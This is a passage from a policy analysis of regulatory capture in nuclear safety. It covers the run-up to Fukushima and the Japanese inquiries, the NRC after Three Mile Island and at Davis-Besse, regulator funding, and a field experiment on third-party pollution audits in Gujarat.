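The main buildings of the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. When construction began in 1967, the designers believed the area had little seismic activity. Two documents from 2002 gave different ways of judging whether 10 metres was enough to protect the buildings from a tsunami.

In February a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating the largest tsunami a plant should expect. Engineers would start from the past tsunami that mattered most for the site, model the fault that caused it, and vary the model to allow for uncertainty. This approach tends to give low estimates for a coast with no record of a very large wave. NAIIC found that the power companies had been improperly involved in producing the method, and that NISA accepted it as a standard without checking whether it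 was valid.

In July a government earthquake committee published a more worrying assessment. It concluded that an earthquake like that of 1896, which caused a devastating tsunami further north, could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. The committee estimated the chance of one somewhere in that zone within 30 years at about 20%. The chance of one directly off Fukushima was lower, which gave TEPCO some room to argue about the urgency.

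The 2006 warning about a blackout came from a study session that NISA and several power companies held after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. An August 2006 paper recorded the participants' view that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings at Fukushima Daiichi and disable the power equipment, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). Tsunehisa Katsumata, TEPCO's president at the time, later testified that nobody had told him this. He said management might have acted if it had known.

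The following month, NISA ordered the reassessment under the new earthquake guide. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009, but the company postponed it to January 2016 on its own initiative. NISA accepted an interim report on one reactor that covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other important safety items. NISA knew that the work was late and that the plant needed reinforcement, but it didn't insist that TEPCO complete the work or reinforce the plant.

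Meanwhile, TEPCO had an affiliated company calculate what the July 2002 assessment would mean for its plant. The company placed a model of the 1896 fault off Fukushima and ran many simulations with different settings. In about April 2008 it reported a maximum tsunami height of 15.707 metres, at the south-eastern edge of the site. The water would be about 2.6 metres deep near the Unit 4 reactor building. TEPCO looked into possible defences, then decided not to build any for the time being and to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research.

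In its own account of these years, TEPCO emphasises its efforts to keep up with the society's work on tsunami probabilities, including a trial analysis that used the Fukushima sites. NAIIC, however, found that TEPCO used biased calculations to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, while also arguing that such calculations were too uncertain to act on. Further research can be a sensible response to a disputed forecast, but it cost TEPCO far less than construction would have, and the company set itself no early date for a decision.

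TEPCO reportedly showed NISA the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. If so, NISA did not ignore that estimate for three years, though it had the warning from 2006 and could have demanded the overdue reassessment at any time. The delay shows how a company can influence a regulator without asking for anything, by deciding when the regulator sees the evidence.

NISA also made its own conduct harder to judge. It neither published nor kept records of its assessments of the plant's tsunami defences or its instructions to reconsider them, so residents and outside scientists could not have discovered how little was happening.

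### What the inquiry concluded

NAIIC interviewed 1,167 people, made more than 2,000 requests for documents, and used its legal power to demand material in 13 cases. It concluded that the relationship between the companies and their regulators was "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'", by which it meant that "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases".

This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it describes a result and does not require that the industry intended it. The Japanese text explains the mechanism in more detail, describing a reversal of roles in which the regulated companies had gained the upper hand over the regulators. TEPCO knew more about its plants than the regulators did, faced little market competition, and used the trade association to get rules postponed or softened. The regulators had their own reasons to go along, since they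 had already certified the plants as safe and a strict new rule would have cast doubt on those decisions and exposed them to lawsuits.

That shared interest makes it hard to divide responsibility. An agency that refuses to admit a mistake may protect the industry even if nobody lobbies it. "Effectively ceases" is probably too strong, since NISA had suspended one of TEPCO's reactors for a year over falsified leak tests. NISA seems to have been more willing to punish dishonesty than to require expensive changes at a plant that already had a licence.

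### National culture and the safety myth

The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a different explanation in his preface to the English summary, where he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed ingrained habits, including "reflexive obedience" and "groupism". He wrote that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same posts.

If Kurokawa is right, capture was only a symptom, and a better-designed agency might have done no better. His explanation differs from Kwak's cultural capture, in which officials absorb the outlook of the companies they supervise, because Kurokawa attributes the outlook to the whole country.

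National culture is a weak explanation, though, because Japanese people also issued the warnings. Japanese seismologists wrote the 2002 assessment, and Japanese regulators were moving towards binding rules on severe accidents in 2010. The US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) compares how the disaster affected five nuclear plants on the same coast and describes key differences. Some of these differences came from the waves, but a habit common to the whole country cannot explain the rest.

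Kurokawa's foreword to the Japanese text is more useful. He points to nearly 50 years of rule by one party, and to companies and ministries that hired people straight from university, promoted them by seniority and employed them for life. Someone with such a career has much to lose by contradicting a predecessor, who may by then be a superior. A government could change at least some of these institutional arrangements.

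Other inquiries emphasised other causes. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet appointed an inquiry that Kan asked to be independent of the existing nuclear administration, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*. The inquiry's chapter on prevention, the Cabinet Secretariat's *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*, covers tsunami science, severe-accident measures, emergency planning, international standards and the organisation of the regulator. Outdated knowledge and poor organisation could explain many of the problems in these areas without any pressure from industry.

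The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recalls that a private inquiry in 2012 identified "the trap of the absolute safety myth" as one factor. Regulators and companies had told the public so often that the plants were safe that any new precaution looked like an admission that they were not. According to the review, the inquiry also thought that operators had learned to excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards. On this account, the state and the companies had each weakened the other's sense of responsibility.

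NAIIC's own evidence supports the idea of a safety myth. From 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission considered bringing Japan's emergency plans up to new international standards. It worried that extra precautions would alarm residents after so many assurances, and that they might also become alarmed about a controversial plan to burn plutonium fuel. The commission therefore had a reason to avoid bad news even without industry lobbying. It had not finished the revision when the tsunami struck.

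### How much of the test Japan meets

Japan meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The 2006 guide defines a public interest that people can dispute, and the regulators departed from it in the operators' favour when they allowed a delay of more than six years in the reassessment. They had favoured the operators on blackouts and severe accidents for even longer.

The evidence on industry action is strongest for severe accidents. The operators stated their motives, lobbied through a trade association, and wrote part of the justification for the weak rules. National energy policy and the regulators' fear of lawsuits also pushed toward weak rules, but Carpenter and Moss require only that industry caused an appreciable part of the departure from the public interest, which it very probably did. This would be corrosive capture, since the companies wanted weaker rules and slower enforcement.

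The case for capture is less complete for tsunamis. TEPCO postponed its work, chose convenient arguments, and seems to have kept its worst estimate to itself for almost three years. NISA tolerated the delay, perhaps because of TEPCO's influence, but perhaps also because it lacked the expertise or confidence to challenge the company. The inquiry blamed capture partly on the regulators' lack of expertise. NISA's missing records make it hard to say more.

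### Whether capture caused the accident

Even if the power companies had captured NISA, a better regulator might not have saved the plant. Japan's Supreme Court considered a version of this question after about 3,700 evacuees sued in four prefectures. In 2020 the Sendai High Court had ruled for a group of them, holding that the industry minister could have foreseen by the end of 2002 that a tsunami might rise above the site.

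On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned that decision. Japan Press Weekly's *Top court unfairly denies state responsibility for damages* (2022), which is hostile to the ruling, reports that three of the four judges found the state not liable. The majority considered what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami implied by the 2002 assessment. Before 2011, the usual defence was to keep the site dry with a seawall or breakwater, so the majority reasoned that TEPCO would probably have built one to match its 2008 estimate, which they considered reasonable and cautious.

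The actual tsunami was much larger than the estimated one. The 2002 assessment had assumed an earthquake with a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2, and the 2011 earthquake reached 9.1. The water near the main buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep, compared with the estimated 2.6 metres. Water also came over the eastern side of the site, where the estimated wave would have stayed below ground level. The majority therefore thought it quite likely that the sea would have flooded the plant even if the minister had acted.

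The majority ruled on causation and did not decide whether the minister should have given the order. But according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno took the ruling to mean that the state's failure to use its powers was not illegal. Some experts complained that the court had cleared the government without examining the major issues, according to a Japanese newspaper's report carried by Stars and Stripes (2022).

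The judges' reasoning about a seawall designed in 2008 is persuasive, but their assumption that TEPCO would have built only a seawall is weak. They based it on the engineering practice of the time, which relied entirely on keeping the site dry. The regulators had helped shape that practice by excusing operators from planning for long blackouts and leaving them to decide how to prepare for severe accidents. If the companies influenced the regulators' decisions, the court's standard for what a reasonable minister would have ordered was partly a product of the capture it was supposed to help assess.

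Other judges have disagreed about what TEPCO could have done. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen (about $94 billion). It found that they could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the scientific data more seriously (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). The Tokyo High Court later overturned that ruling (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*).

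Capture therefore most plausibly contributed to the meltdowns through the rules on blackouts. Spare power supplies, trained staff and a usable emergency manual could have helped whatever the height of the wave. In 2011 the staff at Fukushima Daiichi had to work by torchlight from a manual with missing diagrams. NAIIC judged that, without better preparation, nobody could have changed the outcome once the power had failed. A stricter regulator might have made TEPCO prepare, but the equipment would still have needed to be kept where the sea could not reach it.

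## The US commission after Three Mile Island: a harder case

NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so capture was easy to suspect. The NRC had no such ministry above it, and until 2026 the law protected its commissioners from dismissal over policy. If companies steered the NRC anyway, legal independence protects the public less than its defenders hope.

### What the inquiries found

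The president's inquiry into Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Congress had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion five years earlier, but the inquiry found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected wider safety issues.

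NRC staff could easily postpone a problem that affected several plants by labeling it "generic" and then licensing each plant without solving it. In 1976 the agency's advisory committee of experts asked for more study of possible accidents before Unit 2 at Three Mile Island went into commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue, and two years later the NRC licensed the unit without resolving it.

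Equipment received little review or inspection unless it counted as "safety-related", and the companies made the first decision about what counted. The relief valve that stuck open in 1979 did not count because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve did not count because the relief valve was in front of it. Shortly before the accident, the unit's main NRC inspector completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

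Most of this looks more like bad organisation than capture, but one finding looks more like capture. As early as 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help staff diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than plants had to be designed for, and its opposition delayed the requirement. During the Three Mile Island accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures in the core, which added to the confusion. Japan's operators lobbied against severe-accident rules in much the same way in 2010.

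The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, as it then was, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also criticised the agency severely in its 1980 report. According to *TMI Lessons*, a blog post by Devanney, both inquiries wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners. Devanney, a critic of nuclear over-regulation, doubts that reorganisation would have changed anyone's incentives. Congress kept the five commissioners. The inquiries thought the commissioners' shared authority left nobody properly in charge, but defenders of the NRC's independence now count it as a safeguard.

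### How the reforms worked

Resident inspectors were the most direct answer to inspection by paperwork. An inspector with an office at the plant can look at a valve instead of a record of the valve, and can do so on an ordinary day. But a plant's operator typically writes several hundred reports a month about problems it has found, and the inspectors have time to follow up only some of them.

The NRC also had to get better at using problems at one plant to prevent them at others. In September 1977, a valve malfunctioned at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the control-room staff interrupted the emergency cooling. Staff at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake 18 months later. The NRC had published an account of the Ohio incident that attributed it to the valve and did not mention what the staff had done. One of its inspectors spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take the matter seriously,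 then went directly to two of the commissioners and met with them a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

After the accident, the NRC set up an office to collect reports from all the plants, look for patterns, and send warnings back to the companies. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had recommended such a system in 1978.

The NRC had not applied its stricter emergency planning requirements to plants already running, and its chairman defended this to Congress as balancing cost against safety. A congressional committee found that the cost would not be significant. From 1980, operators had to have plans to protect people within about 10 miles of a plant and practise them with local authorities.

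The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The Kemeny inquiry had found that meeting the NRC's requirements was not enough, according to a 1991 GAO report. INPO's teams include experienced people from other plants, who compare what they see with the industry's best practice and record an "area for improvement" where the gap is large enough. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and mishaps. A company can use the data to compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

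INPO scores each site from 1 (best) to 4 and keeps the score confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid, since their admissions will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The pressure to improve comes from other executives. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those whose plants perform poorly have to answer for it.

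These companies have reason to care about each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. An accident at one plant can also turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is plausible, since American plants buy much of their insurance from a mutual insurer that the industry set up in 1980.

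The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as self-regulation, in which the industry oversees INPO but gives it enough authority to press individual members. Residents near a plant get little direct assurance from this arrangement because they cannot see the ratings. Membership is also voluntary, and Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor startups were balking at joining in April 2026.

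### The 1987 report on "coziness"

In December 1987, the House Subcommittee on General Oversight and Investigations accused the NRC of having become the industry's advocate (*NRC coziness with industry*, 1988). The subcommittee's Democratic majority wrote of the NRC's "unhealthy empathy" for the industry's needs and said the agency yielded to ultimatums after closed meetings with industry leaders.

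The subcommittee said, for example, that the NRC had given in to industry pressure and let companies regulate themselves on drug and alcohol use by plant workers, despite growing reports of it. Subcommittee members also accused senior NRC staff of undermining an investigation into a utility. They called for President Reagan to fire one of the commissioners, Thomas Roberts, over his alleged part in destroying documents that had been leaked to another utility under investigation. Roberts denied wrongdoing.

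The report is not strong evidence by itself. The subcommittee adopted it 3–2 along party lines, and it contained few new disclosures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*. The two Republicans called it "overly critical and in some cases vicious", though they too wanted an independent unit to investigate wrongdoing within the agency. An industry lobbyist complained that the NRC was unpredictable and made life harder for the utilities. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, pointed out that 9 of the 108 licensed plants were then shut for safety deficiencies. In 1989 the agency issued a binding rule on drugs and alcohol, so if industry pressure had influenced it, the effect was brief.

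Some of the NRC's own staff made similar complaints. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had not needed to give in to the industry. It also cites inspectors who told the NRC's Inspector General in 1993 that they had been pressured not to find violations. POGO chose its examples to support its argument, but people inside the agency had less reason to exaggerate than congressional Democrats did.

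### Davis-Besse: the deadline

The strongest evidence concerns Davis-Besse, the plant where the NRC had missed the 1977 warning. A steel lid about six inches thick covers its reactor. In 2001, the lid had 69 tubes, called nozzles, that guided the control rods through it. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. A thin stainless-steel lining protects the underside of the lid, but a cracked nozzle can let acid reach the steel above the lining.

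Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors. At two of them, both at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle instead of along it. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 reactors with this general design. Twelve of the reactors already had a history of cracks or leaks or were highly likely to develop them. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting a reactor down, and the NRC asked the operators of these twelve to do it by 31 December 2001 or explain why it was safe to wait.

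FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay the inspection until a refuelling stop on 30 March 2002. By mid-November, ten of the other high-risk reactors had passed inspection or were going to shut down in time, and an eleventh had a 19-day extension. All six of the other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracks. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. The head of the reactor office, who had the authority to sign it, wrote that without an inspection the agency could not assure adequate protection of the public.

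The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reported in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002) that a senior NRC manager contacted FirstEnergy's president in late November, said that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and have a dedicated member of the control-room staff ready to respond to an accident.

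The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three supported going ahead with the order. The manager running the meeting then narrowed the question to whether a nozzle was likely to blow out, or something equally serious to happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

When the plant shut down in February, inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, none of them an immediate danger. During the repairs, workers discovered that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the steel beside one nozzle. Only the lining, about a third of an inch thick, still held back the water, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

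### Why the NRC let the plant run

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. NRC staff were open about having considered the cost, because reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the agency's official goals. The director of the reactor office said that this goal applied only if the agency could still maintain safety.

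The Inspector General also found that the staff had begun to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the regulations let them act as soon as they lacked "reasonable assurance" that it was safe. GAO pointed out that the higher standard was almost impossible to meet, because the staff could not prove there was a leak without shutting the plant down to look for one. One senior official said the agency was reluctant to act in grey areas because of the burden of litigation. But FirstEnergy's president had already told the director that the company would close the plant voluntarily if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, so the agency could have had it closed without litigation.

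The commissioners' own advisers had also weakened the case for the order by asking why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not on 5 January. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the deadline to give companies time to book scarce inspection equipment. Any deadline is somewhat arbitrary, and the question distracted from the staff's earlier view that they could not assure the public's safety without an inspection.

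Writing for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) called four of the Inspector General's five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the deadline had always allowed for exceptions, that the experts had unanimously seen no significant safety concern, and that the cracks were within the range they had predicted. He also thought it unfair to judge the decision by the cavity, because nobody at the NRC knew about it at the time. He conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner.

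He was right about the cracks, but the unanimous vote is weaker evidence than he suggested, because it followed a split vote and was on an easier question. The staff kept no minutes of the meeting and could not give the Inspector General a list of who had attended. The NRC sent FirstEnergy a written explanation a year later. GAO looked for records of the motive and found nothing to support or refute the Inspector General's explanation.

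GAO's consultants found fault with the NRC's risk estimate. The agency had assumed a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a substantial leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core, which together give about a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. The NRC put the added risk from seven more weeks of operation at about 1 in 200,000, although scaling down the annual figure gives about 1 in 140,000. The larger problem was that the calculation left out corrosion of the lid and included no uncertainty analysis. Even with these omissions, the estimated risk was higher than the NRC generally accepted.

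FirstEnergy had also deceived the agency. In 2006 the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe (Justice Department, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). Prosecutors alleged that staff had claimed to inspect parts of the lid that they could not inspect, and had put misleading captions on photographs. The NRC (2006) had already fined the company $5.45 million, a record for the agency. One employee, David Geisen, received four months of home confinement (Justice Department, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008).

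The deception partly excuses the NRC's staff, but they had judged the photographs too poor to justify an exception and had told FirstEnergy that the plant probably had cracks.

### The years of corrosion

The acid had probably been attacking the lid for several years, so the NRC's greater failure came before the argument about the deadline. Its resident inspectors knew that boric acid deposits had formed on the lid and clogged air monitors, but did not realise what this could mean. During a refuelling stop in 2000, FirstEnergy reportedly showed one inspector photographs of rust and acid on the lid. He did not remember them and said he would not have thought them significant at the time.

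The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants that seemed to be in worse trouble. It considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it made fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. After the NRC began grading plants by colour in April 2000, Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers discovered the cavity. The leak that caused the cavity was an estimated 0.025 gallons a minute, and the rules allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage that the operator could not trace.

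This kind of leak had already caused corrosion at French plants, and France had introduced extensive nozzle inspections. The NRC knew about the French experience but did not treat it as urgent. It had set up an office to analyse operating experience after failing to learn from the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. In 1999, when the plant's lid was probably corroding, the NRC abolished that office and divided its work among other offices to save money and effort.

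INPO inspected the plant throughout these years as well. Whatever its confidential reports contained, they did not get the leak repaired in time.

### The opposite complaint

For decades, the nuclear industry has complained that the NRC is too strict. In the late 1990s, industry representatives told senators that the agency made companies spend resources on matters with little or no safety significance. Senator James Inhofe opened *Senate Hearing 105-918*, the first oversight hearing on the NRC in more than four years, by talking about encouraging growth in the industry. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* (1999), a GAO testimony, criticised the agency for nearly the opposite fault, not being aggressive enough in making utilities obey safety regulations.

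Both complaints can be true, because an agency can demand a great deal of paperwork about minor equipment and still miss a hole in the reactor lid. The Kemeny Commission had warned that the NRC's categories led companies to treat compliance as if it were safety.

A strict regulator can still be captured. Stigler expected established firms to welcome rules that keep competitors out, and slow licensing most harms companies that have not built anything yet. Stein reports that the commissioners completed only 20% of their votes on time after Congress ordered reforms in 2019. They spent more than 18 months on an emergency-planning rule that developers of new reactors needed. But they also delayed a cybersecurity rule proposed in 2017 until the agency withdrew it in 2025, which presumably spared some companies the cost of complying.

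Congress responded to these complaints with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which is meant to make licensing faster and more predictable. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), all former NRC chairs, support efforts of this kind but object to the White House's interventions in 2025.

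They also point out that in 50 years of NRC supervision, radiation from American civilian reactors has killed no one. This is a good record, but major accidents are so rare that a mediocre regulator might have matched it. At Davis-Besse, the safety margin was a third of an inch of steel. Meserve, a co-author, chaired the NRC at the time.

The NRC's expensive rules are better evidence against capture. In 1988 it required plants to be able to cope with a station blackout, five years before Japan's regulators excused operators from planning for a long one. After Fukushima it required better-protected generators, equipment that could be shared between plants, and other improvements. Macfarlane (2025), in *Trump just assaulted the independence of the nuclear regulator*, says the industry might not have made the post-Fukushima changes on its own. She puts their cost at more than $47 billion. That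 would be about $500 million for each reactor now operating, which seems much too high, but even a tenth of it would be a large cost for a captured regulator to impose on the industry.

### How far the NRC meets the test

The delay over instruments in the 1970s fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture well. The NRC had identified a safety need, a trade association opposed it, and the public went without the protection for at least four years.

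Davis-Besse fits less neatly. Its licence set a clear public standard, which allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding any. FirstEnergy worked hard to avoid an early inspection and succeeded, but it gained only six weeks, partly by fraud, and the NRC got nearly all the other high-risk plants inspected on time. A thoroughly captured agency would probably not have set the inspection deadline.

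The staff's demand for absolute proof is more worrying because it could have protected any plant. It might be an example of Kwak's cultural capture, but the staff could also have been responding to senators, who were pressing for lighter regulation, or to a fear of losing in court. Neither the Inspector General nor GAO traced the standard to industry lobbying. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) had urged the NRC to develop guidelines for judging the types and degree of safety problems. In 2004 GAO found that the agency still had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so both timidity and outside influence could affect the decision.

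On this evidence, the companies sometimes influenced the NRC at the public's expense, but they did not control it throughout, the way NAIIC believed the industry controlled Japan's regulators. At worst, this was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public was still much better off with the NRC than without it.

The commissioners' protection from dismissal made little difference at Davis-Besse. No president was threatening them, and the decision was made by an office director who was worried about having enough proof and aware of the company's costs. Legal powers helped more afterwards, when an inspector general, congressional investigators and federal prosecutors could all demand answers. The draft order was still in the files, with the director's statement that he could not assure the public's safety.

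## Funding: who pays the examiner, and who can stop paying

While FirstEnergy was arguing for a later inspection at Davis-Besse, it was helping to fund the NRC. American nuclear operators cover most of the agency's budget through fees. In many industries, this arrangement would be a conflict of interest.

Asking who pays an examiner combines three questions: where the money comes from, who decides the amount, and whether the company under examination can switch to a different examiner. FirstEnergy had to pay the NRC, but it did not set the amount and could not hire a more lenient regulator instead.

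### Fees in America, taxes in Japan

A 1990 budget act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 revised the system but still requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget, apart from work that Congress has exempted, such as homeland security and preparing to regulate advanced reactors. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the agency $971.5 million. Fees were to cover $818.8 million of this, or about 84%, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

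Most companies pay $337 for each hour that NRC staff spend on their licences and inspections. The agency divides the rest of the cost among licence holders as annual fees, which came to about $5.6 million for each of the 95 operating reactors. Congress has already fixed the total, so extra hourly income from a slow review reduces the annual fees instead of giving the NRC more money.

An operator can ask Congress to shrink the NRC, though it can't lower its bill by arguing with an inspector. It has a reason to ask because, under fee recovery, most of the savings from a cut would go to the industry rather than to taxpayers. In 1998, when companies were complaining about needless rules, senators threatened to cut the agency's budget. Such a threat affects everyone who works there. The 1998 threat may have contributed to the staff's strong reluctance to shut down Davis-Besse three years later,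 although that is hard to show.

The president has also influenced the fees. To carry out Executive Order 14300, the NRC capped what it may charge for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, starting in August 2026. The agency expects the caps to make costs predictable and its staff more efficient. But once a review reaches the cap, the NRC cannot bill the applicant for any more work, however difficult the design, and other licence holders would presumably have to pay for the rest. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that generally supports fee reform, doubted that caps would improve efficiency and asked the NRC to leave them out.

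Congress can also use its control of the money to ask questions. In the letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee published in September, Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC how much it was spending to rewrite the rules and which fees were paying for it. They also asked whether it had postponed or narrowed any inspections to free staff for the work.

NISA, by contrast, got its money from taxes, through METI's budget. In fiscal 2010 it had 32.55 billion yen, about 14% less than two years earlier, according to the Government of Japan. Nearly two-thirds of this went to the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which carried out many of the inspections and gave NISA technical advice. That organization collected some inspection fees from operators, but most of its income came from the state, and it needed the METI minister's approval for its plans.

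Judged only by its source of funding, NISA looked like the more independent of the two regulators. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), foreign experts who reviewed NISA for six days in June 2007 judged it "effectively independent" of the energy agency it belonged to, and suggested only that Japanese law could make this clearer.

NISA was funded by taxes, yet it let TEPCO postpone its earthquake reassessment for years. The NRC was funded by operators' fees when it made them pay for expensive improvements after Fukushima. The two agencies differed in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of funding. But it shows that a regulator funded by industry can still impose costs on it, and that tax funding does not guarantee that a regulator will.

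### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. If the auditor hides the fault, somebody may find out, and the auditor could lose its licence and its other clients. If it reports the fault, the client may hire someone else next year. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if

*p* × *C* > *q* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, *C* is what exposure would cost the auditor, *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client, and *V* is the value of that client's future fees, after expenses.

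Suppose a client is worth $200,000 a year to an auditor, who expects to keep it for five years, so *V* is $1 million. If an unwelcome report has a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $500,000 on average. A lie has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost $4 million, so lying costs $200,000 on average and the auditor lies. Honesty would be cheaper if the chance of exposure rose above 12.5% or the chance of losing the client fell below 20%.

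For a regulator with no rival, *q* is zero because the operator cannot leave, so even a small chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice. But a legislature or ministry that controls the budget can penalize a strict finding by cutting funds, as a client could by leaving. If a strict finding has a 2% chance of provoking a $20 million cut, honesty costs the agency $400,000 on average, and with the same figures for exposure, the agency has a reason to keep quiet. NRC commissioners used to have protection from dismissal, which was meant to reduce a similar risk to them personally.

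A severe penalty for lying may do little to deter an auditor who expects to escape it. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Exposure led to Andersen's collapse soon after Enron's. The people handling the Enron account presumably thought exposure was unlikely, or cared more about their own income than about the firm's survival.

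The inequality leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest even when honesty is against their interests. It also assumes that the auditor already knows about the fault. Looking for faults properly takes time and money, and a client who only wants a favourable report has no reason to pay for it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

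By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

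The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

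Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured a sample of these plants, they found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

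The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. At plants under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

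The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The average is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank by almost half, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

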